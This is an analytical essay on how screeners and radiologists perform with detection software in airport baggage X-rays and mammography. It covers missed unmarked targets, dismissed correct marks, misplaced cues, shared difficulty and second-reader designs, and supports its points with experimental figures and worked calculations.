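Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs, whichever version they used. The weakest version marked 21% of the bombs. Even if screeners caught all the marked bombs, they must have found at least 73% of the unmarked ones (58 of every 79).

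The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues gives a similar result. The software marked 48 of 64 bombs, and three groups of screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs. By the same arithmetic, they found at least 60% to 72% of the 16 unmarked ones.

These minimums are well above the 39% of unmarked cancers that the median reader found in Taib and colleagues' study, but they don't rule out harm from the software. For example, a screener who would find 85% of the bombs without the software and 73% of the unmarked ones with it would have lost 12 points. The 2020 study had a group without software, but the published summary doesn't separate marked from unmarked bombs. The 2025 study had no such group.

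Screeners probably did well because a complete bomb is easy for a trained person to recognise. They were more confident about complete bombs than about explosive charges on their own, and the software helped them less with the bombs. People who can find something without an aid have less reason to assume it is absent when the aid doesn't flag it.

Experience seems to matter in the same way. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two airports with and without the software. Those with less than a year in the job improved substantially with it on both complete bombs and lone charges, while more experienced screeners improved only on lone charges.

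### Ignoring the marks

With the version that marked 86% of explosives, screeners ignored about half of the correct marks on lone charges. They would have found more of these charges by always agreeing with the software. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

The last two columns of the table are almost identical, so screeners seem to have acted on marks about as often as the marks were right. That isn't the best strategy when a missed bomb is so much worse than a false alarm. The figures imply that about 9% of the images in the experiment contained explosives. CASRA estimates that the share at a checkpoint is 1% to 2%, including inserted images and undercover tests. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the first version's marks would be right, and screeners who acted on marks only that often would ignore nearly all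 of them.

Skilled readers may have come to distrust the older mammography software in the same way, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested.

A screener who ignores many of the software's marks can still wrongly trust it when it marks nothing, because compliance with marks and reliance on their absence are separate habits.

### Bombs hidden in electronics

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) made bombs much harder to recognise by building them into devices such as laptops, speakerphones and kettles. They analysed data from 98 screeners, who each saw 384 images. Sixteen contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all inside electronic devices.

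One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no software. A second group saw them in trays with software that marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 9% of the harmless images. A third group had software of the same quality but saw the devices packed inside bags.

| With the software | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs found | 58% | 46% |
| Unmarked bombs found | 40% | 18% |
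| Harmless images without a mark that screeners cleared | 91% | 97% |

Screeners therefore missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. The researchers conclude that the screeners relied too much on the software. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because some of these bombs would be hard for anybody to find.

The tray results limit how large the loss could be. The group with software found about 54% of all the bombs, marked and unmarked, significantly more than the group without software. If the four unmarked bombs were no easier to find than the others, the group without software must have found fewer than 54% of those too, so the software lowered detection of the unmarked bombs by at most about 14 percentage points, and possibly not at all.

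No group searched packed bags for bombs without the software, so we can't tell how much of the 82% miss rate is due to it. The difference between trays and bags seems to come mostly from screeners being stricter with bags. Using the same calculation as for the mammography studies, we get a d′ for unmarked images of about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags, so screeners were almost as good at telling bombs from harmless devices in bags. The criterion rises from about 0.8 to 1.4, which means they wanted much more evidence before stopping a bag. The stricter criterion alone would have lowered the share of unmarked bombs found to about 21%, close to the actual 18%. In the British mammography studies, a stricter criterion also seemed to explain much, but not all, of the loss on unmarked cancers.

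Each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, so these calculations are rough. The unmarked bombs may also have been harder or easier than average, since experts chose by hand where to put the frames.

### Guns and knives

A missing mark is evidence about a threat only if the software looks for that threat. By the earlier formula, a missing mark multiplies the odds of a target by the share of targets left unmarked, divided by the share of harmless images left unmarked. Software that detects only explosives should put a frame on a bag with a knife about as often as on a harmless bag, say 7% of the time. A missing frame then multiplies the odds of a knife by 0.93/0.93, or 1, so the screener should search for knives as carefully as before.

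Screeners seem to find threats even when the software does not flag them. In the 2022 experiment, the software put no frames on images with a gun or a knife, and it made no difference to how many guns and knives screeners found in the trays. The test was fairly easy, though. Screeners found guns very well, and there are few places in a laptop to hide a knife. In an airport, the software would also sometimes mark a harmless part of an image that contained a gun or a knife, which never happened in the experiment.

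Huegli and colleagues tested that situation in 2025. They randomly assigned screeners to three groups and analysed results from 99 of them. Each screener judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. For every group, the software marked 48 bombs correctly and placed 32 wrong marks. In the first group, all the wrong marks were on harmless bags. In the second, they were all on bags with a gun or a knife, but not on the weapon. In the third, half were of each kind.

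The second and third groups found fewer knives than the first, by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns was smaller and less consistent, probably because guns are larger and vary less in shape.

The effect of a misplaced frame may be much larger than 8 points. Only 16 of the 32 knife images in the second group had a frame, and only 8 in the third. If screeners did no worse on the knife images without a frame, the loss on the framed images would be about 16 points in the second group and about 32 in the third. The published averages don't show whether this happened. Screeners may also have searched less carefully for knives in general.

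Expectation can't explain why the second group did worse. In that group, a wrong frame always meant that a gun or a knife was elsewhere in the bag, so anyone who noticed the pattern had reason to keep looking. The researchers think that some screeners did notice, which would explain why the second group did no worse than the third despite seeing twice as many misplaced frames. In an airport, a wrong frame is almost always on a harmless bag, so screeners would learn that a wrong frame usually means there is no threat. The researchers expect a larger loss in airports for this reason and because real threats are rarer there than in the experiment.

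That makes distraction the more likely cause, as in the experiments with Ts and Ls and the one where a radiologist ignored the marked regions. Screeners with misplaced frames took no less time to decide, so there is no sign that they quit early. The experiment didn't track eye movements, so we can't tell whether they looked at the knives. If they didn't, more practice might not help much. In *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched X-ray images of bags for knives in five sessions. People improved with practice because they got better at recognising knives, not because they scanned the images more effectively.

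### When the cue is right but something matters more

No image in the baggage experiments by Huegli's group contained more than one threat, so the experiments can't show what happens when the software correctly marks a bomb in a bag that also contains a gun. In military research, Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens found that a cue to one target made people less likely to detect a more important target that had no cue. The cue was correct, so an aid that makes fewer mistakes would not solve the problem.

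Wickens has since studied cues in augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on the wearer's view. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of cue and examined what happened when the automation made a mistake. As the title suggests, a cue can be so convincing that people follow it when they shouldn't.

In Berbaum's 2007 experiment, the closest parallel in radiology, correct marks on lung nodules did not clearly make readers miss more of the other abnormalities. This is more reassuring than the military result, but the readers were told to describe anything else abnormal after dealing with each mark, which may have prevented extra misses.

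### Pointing to a spot or warning about the whole bag

A direct cue, such as a red frame, shows where a threat might be, while an indirect cue only warns that there may be one somewhere in the image. A direct cue can save the screener a search, but it can also point to the wrong place. An indirect cue can't point to the wrong place, but its absence implies that the whole bag is clear.

Goh's 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared the two kinds of cue in a luggage-screening task. In a related paper from the same year, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in greyscale X-ray images. According to Huegli and colleagues, direct cues helped the students, especially when the aid was reliable, but they missed most of the knives when a cue pointed to the wrong place.

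This is a much larger failure than professional screeners showed with knives in 2025. Huegli and colleagues suggest that their colour images made knives easier to see. The students were also untrained, and their aid was supposed to find knives, so a frame in the wrong place suggested that the rest of the bag was safe. A frame from explosives software does not indicate where a knife is. A misplaced mark may therefore both distract and reassure people when the aid is meant to find the target, but should only distract them when it isn't.

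In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) studied a warning about the whole bag. They had 45 novices look for guns and knives with an aid that showed red for a threat and green for no threat, and was right 85% of the time. After a glimpse of the full image, the volunteers had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. This let the researchers measure, without eye tracking, how much of each image people inspected.

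Volunteers uncovered more of an image when it contained no threat, because they found nothing that let them stop. The difference was 22 percentage points without the aid and 18 with it. The researchers attribute the smaller difference to people giving up sooner on threat-free bags when they had the aid. The Dutch radiologists did something similar when the software rated a mammogram as low risk.

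Searching less after a green signal was mostly sensible in this experiment. In each block of 60 images, the aid showed green for 22 harmless bags and one bag with a threat, so about 4% of the bags marked green held a threat, compared with half of all bags. But the aid missed only two threats per volunteer, and the published results don't report those cases separately. The experiment is therefore evidence that an "all clear" shortens a search, but not that it makes people miss more threats.

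The volunteers did slightly worse with the aid, mainly because they followed some of its false alarms. They judged 88.3% of images correctly without it and 86.3% with it.

Half of the volunteers had 5 seconds per image and the other half had 10. Those with less time were right less often (83.7% against 90.4%) and inspected less of the threat-free bags. Time pressure didn't make them depend more on the aid, although earlier studies with tighter time limits had found that it did. Most threats were in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, volunteers were about 5 percentage points more accurate when the threat was in that quarter, but with 10 seconds its location made no difference. People in a hurry seem to search the most likely places first and run out of time for the rest. If a mark makes one place look likely, a busy radiologist might do the same.

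### Sending every marked bag to a second search

The Swiss researchers recommend that airports send every marked bag to a second search instead of asking screeners to judge the frames. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that this approach detected more explosives than either letting screeners decide or using no software, with slightly more false alarms. An older review by the US National Academies noted that one explosives detection machine's effectiveness depended heavily on how well people dealt with its alarms.

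This policy solves the cry-wolf problem, because nobody can dismiss a correct mark. It would also help with misplaced frames, since a colleague might find the knife when opening the bag. It does not directly help with bags that have no frame, and the researchers stress that screeners must still look for bombs as well as guns and knives. It also depends on few false alarms. The researchers think airports could search 5% of bags without extra staff, but that 20% would be impractical.

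Hospitals can't easily copy it. With the older mammography software, recalling every woman with a mark would have meant recalling most women. Even with a better program, a recall is much more burdensome than opening a bag.

Airport software is also starting to cover more kinds of threat. Chavaillaz et al. (2019), in *Expertise, Trust, and Baggage Screening*, report that airports were already testing programs that detect guns and knives. The manufacturer Smiths Detection says in *Next major advance in checkpoint security* that such software is being certified.

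Such software should find more weapons, but it will also make a missing frame evidence that a bag holds no weapon. Suppose it marks 90% of knives and leaves 90% of harmless bags unmarked. A missing frame, which previously had no bearing on whether a bag held a knife, would then cut the odds of one to a ninth. Screeners now search for knives just as carefully when there is no frame, but they would then have a reason to search less carefully, as radiologists already have with software that is supposed to mark every cancer.

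## Why do a reader and an AI together find less than independent detection predicts?

Suppose a radiologist finds 75 of 100 cancers alone and a program marks 80 of the same 100. If their misses are independent, the program marks 20 of the 25 cancers she misses, and together they could find 95. Real pairs usually find fewer because the reader and the program tend to miss the same cancers, the reader dismisses some correct marks, and she may find fewer unmarked cancers than she would alone. Neglect of unmarked targets caused most of the shortfall in the experiment with Ts and Ls, but the other two causes were larger in two studies of older mammography software.

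### The estimate and its price

Let h be the reader's sensitivity and a the AI's. The reader misses a share 1 − h of the cancers and the AI misses 1 − a. If their misses are unrelated, the share that escapes both is the product of the two, so the independent-detection estimate is

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

This equals a + (1 − a)h, which is the AI's finds plus the reader's usual share of whatever the AI leaves.

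To reach this figure, the reader has to keep every correct finding, both her own and the AI's. Since she can't tell which findings are correct, she would have to keep the false alarms too. If she clears 90% of healthy women and the AI leaves 90% of them unmarked, together they clear only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and she recalls 19% of healthy women instead of 10%. Older software produced many more false alarms. In the British trial with 50 readers, about 99 of the 120 healthy women had at least one false mark. So a reader who falls short of the estimate isn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

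### Cancers that both miss

The reader's misses and the AI's are rarely independent, because a faint cancer in dense tissue is hard for both to detect. Suppose half of the cancers are easy, and the reader misses 5% of them and the AI 2%. The other half are hard, and the reader misses 45% and the AI 38%. Overall, the reader misses 25% and the AI 20%, as in the opening example, so independent detection again predicts that together they find 95%. But both miss 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the easy cancers and 0.45 × 0.38 = 17.1% of the hard ones. That averages 8.6%, so together they find 91.4%.

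Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general rule, which they took from the study of backup systems in engineering:

joint misses = (1 − h)(1 − a) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two chances of a miss rise and fall together from case to case. In the example, the reader's chance of a miss is 20 points above her average on hard cancers and 20 below it on easy ones, while the AI's is 18 points above and 18 below its own average. The covariance is 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036, which is the 3.6-point gap between 95% and 91.4%.

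The covariance can also be negative. If the AI instead missed 38% of the easy cancers and 2% of the hard ones, the pair would find 98.6%, even though neither had improved on average. With a program that missed 50% of the easy cancers and 10% of the hard ones, or 30% overall, the pair would still find 96.5%. Strigini and colleagues also argue, though without these numbers, that software can be very useful if it is good at what people find hard, even if it is much worse on most other cancers. A manufacturer that only tries to raise average sensitivity could overlook this benefit.

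### How far do AI and radiologists overlap?

One way to measure the overlap between the cancers radiologists find and those a program finds is to have them read the same mammograms separately, so that neither influences the other. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* did this for 143 cancers found within a year of a screening. The radiologists and the program both found 79 of them, the radiologists alone found 21, the program alone found 17, and neither found 26. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. Both found 205 of them, the radiologists alone found 38, the program alone found 66, and neither found 145.

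*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested an AI program on a larger set of 249,402 Danish screenings. Two radiologists had read each one, and disagreements went to arbitration. Screening caught about 1,476 of the 2,033 cancers. The other 557 or so were interval cancers, discovered after a screening that had found nothing. With its threshold set to match the first readers' average sensitivity, the program flagged 1,166 of the cancers that screening had caught (79%) but only 126 of the interval cancers (23%).

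| Cancers | Found by radiologists | Found by AI | Found by at least one | Independent-detection estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 within a year of screening | 69.9% | 67.1% | 81.8% | 90.1% |
| 454 in the opposite breast | 53.5% | 59.7% | 68.1% | 81.3% |
| 2,033 in Danish screening | 72.6% | 63.6% | 78.8% | 90.0% |

In all three sets, roughly twice as many cancers were missed by both the reader and the AI as would have been if their misses were unrelated. Their combined detection rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than independence predicts, even before any reader had seen an AI mark.

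Much of the shortfall may come from cancers that nobody could have found on the mammogram. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, and doctors found many of the missed cancers in the second set by other means, such as ultrasound or MRI. If misses on the visible cancers among the 143 were unrelated, then given the other three numbers, only 21 × 17 / 79, or four or five, would have escaped both the reader and the AI. The other 21 or 22 that both missed, about 15% of the total, would have to be invisible. The same calculation gives about 29% for the second set and 20% for the Danish one. These figures are believable because *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* reports that earlier studies put the share of breast cancers that don't show on a mammogram at 9% to 30%.

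Software can detect some cancers that people cannot see, though. In that study, a program correctly detected 31.3% of cancers that were occult, meaning not visible to readers on the mammogram. The programs in the table detected cancers in general much more often, so the difficulty is partly shared by people and software.

The cancers that only the AI misses also seem to differ from those that only human readers miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which a program and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the program missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the readers missed. Because the study selected cancers for this disagreement, it can't show how common such cases are. But it suggests that readers can help find small cancers and the program can help find larger ones that blend into their surroundings.

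Overlap also depends on the program and the task. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the older software in the British trial missed most of the cancers that most readers missed. In colonoscopy, Troya's viewers were slowest on many of the same polyps as the software. But Taib's British readers, reading without their program, found 71% of the cancers it had missed.

### Splitting the shortfall

Once the reader can see the marks, her sensitivity is an average over marked and unmarked lesions. If she finds a share m of the marked ones and u of the unmarked ones, then

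S = a × m + (1 − a) × u

In the experiment by Drew and colleagues, the aid marked 75% of the Ts. People using it found 97% of the marked Ts and 56% of the unmarked ones, or 86.8% overall. People without the aid found 81%, so independent detection predicts that a person and the aid together would find 1 − 0.19 × 0.25 = 95.3%, which is 8.5 points higher. Dismissed or overlooked marks account for 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 points of this gap, and neglect of unmarked Ts accounts for 0.25 × (81 − 56) = 6.25 points. Shared difficulty plays no part, because the aid skipped Ts at random.

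With real software, the unmarked lesions are harder to begin with. To separate that from neglect, we need v, the share of the unmarked lesions that readers find when they work without the software. The shortfall then splits exactly into

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)(h − v) + (1 − a)(v − u)

The terms are dismissed marks, shared difficulty and neglect, in that order. The middle term is the covariance in another form.

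The British trial allows this calculation because the same readers read the same 60 cancers with and without the marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) report in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* that readers without the marks missed 14.0% of the cancers the software marked and 57.1% of those it didn't. With the marks, they missed 12.4% and 59.4%. The table adds Stephen Taplin's American study of older software and the Japanese chest X-ray study by Matsumoto's group, with results pooled across its three radiologists. Taplin's row is rounded because the share of cancers marked can only be estimated from the published figures, at about 60%.

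| | Estimate | Found with marks | Lost to shared difficulty | Lost to dismissed marks | Lost to neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ts and Ls | 95.3% | 86.8% | 0 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| British trial | 93.8% | 75.8% | 8.1 | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| Taplin's study | 86% | 62% | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Chest X-rays | 93.8% | 80.3% | 2.4 | 8.6 | 2.5 |

Neglect is the smallest or nearly the smallest loss in every study with real images. In the British trial, it was small enough to be due to chance. On the chest X-rays, all of it came from the one radiologist who almost always followed the boxes.

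The column understates the harm to patients with unmarked lesions, because it multiplies the loss by the share of lesions without a mark. Taib and colleagues found a 32-point drop in sensitivity on unmarked cancers, which would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points if a program left 10% of cancers unmarked. A trial that measured only overall sensitivity would struggle to detect a drop that small, even though about a third of the women with unmarked cancers would be worse off.

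The trial did detect a change when the software put no marks on the mammograms of healthy women. Readers wrongly recalled 9.7% of these women, down from 15.5% without the software. Alberdi and colleagues divided the cases by whether they showed cancer and whether the software was right, and this was the only statistically significant change they found. So in this set, the reassurance readers drew from a blank printout mostly helped healthy women.

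### Correct marks that readers dismiss

In the British trial, readers working without the software missed cancers in 741 of 2,994 readings (24.7%). The software had a correct mark for 314 of these misses. If the marks had corrected all 314 and caused no new misses, the miss rate with the software would have been 14.3%, but it was 24.2%.

When readers saw the marks, 147 misses of correctly marked cancers became recalls, but 113 recalls became misses. A correct mark is unlikely to make a reader miss a cancer very often, so many of the changes in both directions are probably the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same film twice. The table counts misses caused by this inconsistency as dismissed marks, because a reader who accepted every correct mark would recall every marked cancer.

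Readers missed a correctly marked cancer 279 times, and 144 of those misses were on cancers that most readers had found without help, so the dismissed cancers were not all faint.

Observers who sat with the readers saw them dismiss some correct marks. The readers wanted to know what each mark "meant", and they explained many away as overlapping shadows or harmless features. They also came to expect marks on certain features, and an expected mark gave them little new information because they had often already judged the spot benign.

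A reader who dismisses false marks will also dismiss some correct ones. The imaginary reader from the section on expectation gives the marks exactly the weight they deserve. She finds 91.5% of cancers, while the independent-detection estimate for her and the software is 98%. Of the 6.5-point difference, 2.7 points come from correct marks she dismisses and 3.8 from cancers she misses because she needs stronger evidence to report an area the software hasn't marked. Even perfect use of ordinary marks therefore falls short of the estimate, but it produces far fewer false alarms.

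Strigini and colleagues show what dismissed marks mean for anybody trying to improve the software. They use invented but realistic numbers, in which 90% of cancers in the clinic are easy and 10% difficult:

| | Software misses | Readers miss, with a correct mark | Readers miss, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cancers | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Readers using this software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% would lower that to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though only a tenth of cancers are difficult, because a mark raises readers' detection rate by 50 percentage points on difficult cancers and only 4 on easy ones. If the software marked every cancer, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they would dismiss marks at the same rate.

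The researchers warn that a large difference between marked and unmarked cancers doesn't prove that marks have a large effect. Cancers labelled "difficult" may still vary in difficulty, so that both the software and the reader find the easier ones and miss the harder ones. They also expect the calculation to hold only for small changes, because readers may become less attentive as the software improves.

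### When do gains and losses balance?

An aid leaves sensitivity unchanged when S equals h. Solving a × m + (1 − a) × u = h for a gives the break-even point:

a = (h − u) / (m − u)

For the Ts and Ls, the break-even point is (0.81 − 0.56) / (0.97 − 0.56), or about 61%, as given earlier. In the worst case, where people find none of the unmarked Ts but still 97% of the marked ones, the aid would break even at 0.81 / 0.97, or about 84%. Above that level, they would find more Ts than they found alone even then.

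When the unmarked lesions are harder, detection with and without the aid has to be compared separately for marked and unmarked lesions. The break-even point, the share of lesions the software must mark for the gains to offset the losses, is the loss on unmarked lesions divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on marked ones. In the British trial, readers gained 1.6 points on marked cancers and lost 2.3 on unmarked ones, so the software had to mark about 60% of cancers, and it marked 75%. Taplin's radiologists gained only 0.4 points and lost 7.3, so their software had to mark about 95%, and it marked about 60%. On the chest X-rays, a gain of 17 points and a loss of 12.5 put the break-even point at 42%, well below the 80% that the boxes covered. These figures are rough, especially the British one, where neither change was statistically significant. But they show that an aid can fail to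 break even because readers gain almost nothing from its correct marks.

The break-even point treats m and u as fixed, although both change with how much readers trust the aid. It also counts every lesion equally, so a slow-growing tumour that a mark reveals makes up for an aggressive one that a reader overlooks.

The independent-detection prediction also ignores false alarms. Among 10,000 screened women, 50 of them with cancer, a 5-point gain in sensitivity means two or three more cancers found. If the marks lead readers to recall one more healthy woman in every hundred, about 100 more women come back for tests. Drew told AuntMinnie that in his experiment the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly balanced, "yielding no net benefit". Sensitivity, however, was almost 6 points higher with the aid. He may have been thinking of a measure that includes false alarms, or have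 considered the difference too small to be reliable.

### When two readers disagree

A screening programme could treat the AI as a separate reader and have a third person arbitrate disagreements. Nobody then has to search with marks on the screen, but the arbitrator can still dismiss a correct finding. If the arbitrator keeps a share k of the cancers that only the reader or only the AI found, the programme finds all the cancers that both found plus k times the number that only one found.

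Of the 143 cancers in the first overlap study, the radiologists and the AI both found 79, and another 38 were found by one but not the other. An arbitrator who kept all 38 would bring the total to 117. One who kept half would bring it to 98, two fewer than the radiologists found without AI. The arbitrator would have to keep more than 55% of the disputed cancers for the AI to increase the number found. Among women with an earlier breast cancer, for whom the program could add more, 37% would be enough.

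Real arbitrators may find this hard, because the disputed cancers are the ones that look doubtful. The 14 radiologists who examined the 26 disputed cancers often described low visibility or indistinct margins.

The Danish figures give some idea of how many cancers are lost after one reader flags them. First readers flagged 39 of the women who later turned out to have interval cancers. In each case, either the second reader and the arbitrator overruled the first reader, or further tests found nothing. Those 39 are 3% of the 1,291 cancers that first readers flagged, which seems a modest loss. But the figure reflects disagreements between two radiologists, and arbitrators might overrule an AI more or less readily.

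A radiologist who reads alone with marks has to settle the same kind of disagreement, but one of the two opinions is her own. Readers in the British trial changed their minds on 147 (47%) of the 314 occasions when a correct mark contradicted their unaided verdict. Some of those changes were probably due to chance.

### People and AI in other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Falling short of the independent-detection estimate therefore matters more than it would if people with AI did better than either could alone.

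When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If their errors had been unrelated and people had always known which answer to trust when they disagreed, the combination would have been right 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

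Doctors who use an AI can do worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which the median score on diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. In the Dutch mammography study too, the program alone did better than the radiologists who used it.

These averages should be interpreted cautiously. The better of two performers in a small experiment may have been partly lucky, which makes the comparison harsher than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), nevertheless found a somewhat larger loss relative to the better of the two (−0.35), and again a gain over people alone (0.53). It covers only generative AI, which excludes ordinary detection software. AI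 agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic. They note that combining separate human and AI judgements with a statistical formula reliably beats either one alone. Problems arise when a person has to take the AI's advice into account, and they argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn how. The typical study had 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

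Combinations tended to do better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Berger and colleagues add that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late, as it usually is in screening.

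## Can AI serve as a safety net for missed lesions?

Calling a detection AI a safety net can mean that it catches cancers the radiologist misses, or that the radiologist catches cancers the AI misses. Hospitals usually want both. But a radiologist can only make up for the AI's misses if she searches the unmarked parts of the image as well as she would without it. In Taib's study, British readers using the program found little more than half as many of the cancers it had missed as they did with it off.

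### Catching the radiologist's misses

The software can catch a cancer the radiologist has missed only if it marks the cancer and she believes the mark. Researchers who designed a deep-learning program as a safety net calculated that it would have raised 8.5 alerts per 1,000 cases and caught 11.7% of the cancers that radiologists missed. Most of the cancers it caught were visible when an expert looked again. If radiologists miss about two cancers per 1,000 women, the program would raise about 36 alerts for every missed cancer it caught. A radiologist who has to dismiss 35 alerts for each cancer may well dismiss the alert for the cancer too.

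Radiologists dismissed most of the marks made by older software. PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015), a summary on a US patient-safety website, describes an experiment in which the software reduced errors but radiologists ignored more than two thirds of its marks. In two other American studies, radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the marks, and the area under the curve rose only from 0.71 to 0.72.

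An alert that appears after the radiologist has reached her conclusion can't distract her while she searches. But she may search less carefully because she knows it is coming.

### Does knowing that marks will follow weaken the first search?

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* with 52 volunteers who were not experts in reading mammograms. Each volunteer looked for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in 100 computer-generated images with an aid and 100 without one. With the aid, they searched each image first without marks and then again with them, as radiologists were supposed to do with CAD. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 volunteers.

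Volunteers covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks were coming (p < 0.001). Based on the test statistic, the average drop was about 0.8 standard deviations of the volunteers' individual changes in coverage, so roughly four in five probably covered less. They found more of the marked clusters with the aid than without it, and their sensitivity to the unmarked clusters did not change significantly (p = 0.38).

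Searching less of each image should have made the volunteers miss more unmarked clusters, because a cluster could be anywhere in these images, whereas a radiologist knows where in the breast to look first. They may have made up for it in the second search, when they could look anywhere again. The experiment may also have had too few unmarked clusters to show an effect. In the later experiment with interactive marks, which used the same images and set-up, Du-Crow and colleagues left only 4 of 40 clusters unmarked. If the 2019 experiment did the same, each additional miss lowered a volunteer's score on unmarked clusters by 25 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people search less when they expect help, but weak evidence that searching less does no harm.

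A weaker first search also makes the software look better than it is. Some studies compare a reader's verdict just before she sees the marks with her verdict just after. Suppose a radiologist finds 75 of 100 cancers when she reads alone, but only 70 when she knows that marks will follow, and 80 once she has seen them. The study would measure a gain of ten cancers, but the true gain over reading alone is five. Du-Crow and colleagues warn that studies of CAD's benefit should allow for this.

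### What a search without marks can repair

Showing marks only after an unaided search prevents them from drawing the radiologist's eyes away from the rest of the breast. She also looks at every unmarked cancer before she knows that it has no mark. If she records her findings before the marks appear, and can add to them afterwards but not withdraw them, she can't drop a suspicion just because the software hasn't confirmed it, although she will also keep more false alarms. But this reading order can't make the first search careful, as the 2019 experiment suggests. It also can't help with a cancer that she would have dismissed anyway or that nobody could see. Nor does it correct a stricter criterion, where she demands more evidence on the first search because she expects the software to point out the real cancers.

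Second-reader use also prolongs reading, especially for scans with many images, according to researchers in a Chinese breast ultrasound study covered by the trade publication Health Imaging. Concurrent reading shortened it in their study. A hospital that bought the software to save time therefore has a reason to skip the unaided search.

Interactive marks are a compromise, because the radiologist sees a mark only after clicking on a spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a study in which readers detected 73 of 80 cases with interactive marks and 67 of 80 with ordinary ones. The researchers note that readers clicked on few places and so saw fewer false marks.

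However, interactive marks may not protect a lesion that the reader has noticed but is unsure about. In the first of Du-Crow and colleagues' experiments with these marks, the typical volunteer clicked on about 108 spots that had no mark available and reported a cluster at only about 1% of them. The researchers think volunteers may have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance that the spot was harmless. It usually was, but a volunteer who clicked on one of the four unmarked clusters would have got the same reassurance.

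### Older software in routine screening

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CAD program for mammography in 1998, and by 2010 American radiologists were using CAD for about 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. Researchers could therefore study millions of routine screenings.

An early study covered 43 American mammography facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the ImageChecker, the program used in the British trial. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, describes a larger analysis of 90 facilities and 1.6 million mammograms. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a third study, of 323,973 women. The randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* instead tested whether one reader with CAD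 could replace two readers without it.

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 US facilities, before and after adopting CAD | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| US facilities that adopted CAD, 1998–2006 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| 323,973 women, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Two readers without CAD, one reader with it | 87.7% | 87.2% | 97.4% | 96.9% |

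The 3.6-point gain in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.32), since the seven facilities saw only 156 women with cancer after adopting CAD. Their cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, while their biopsy rate rose by about 20%.

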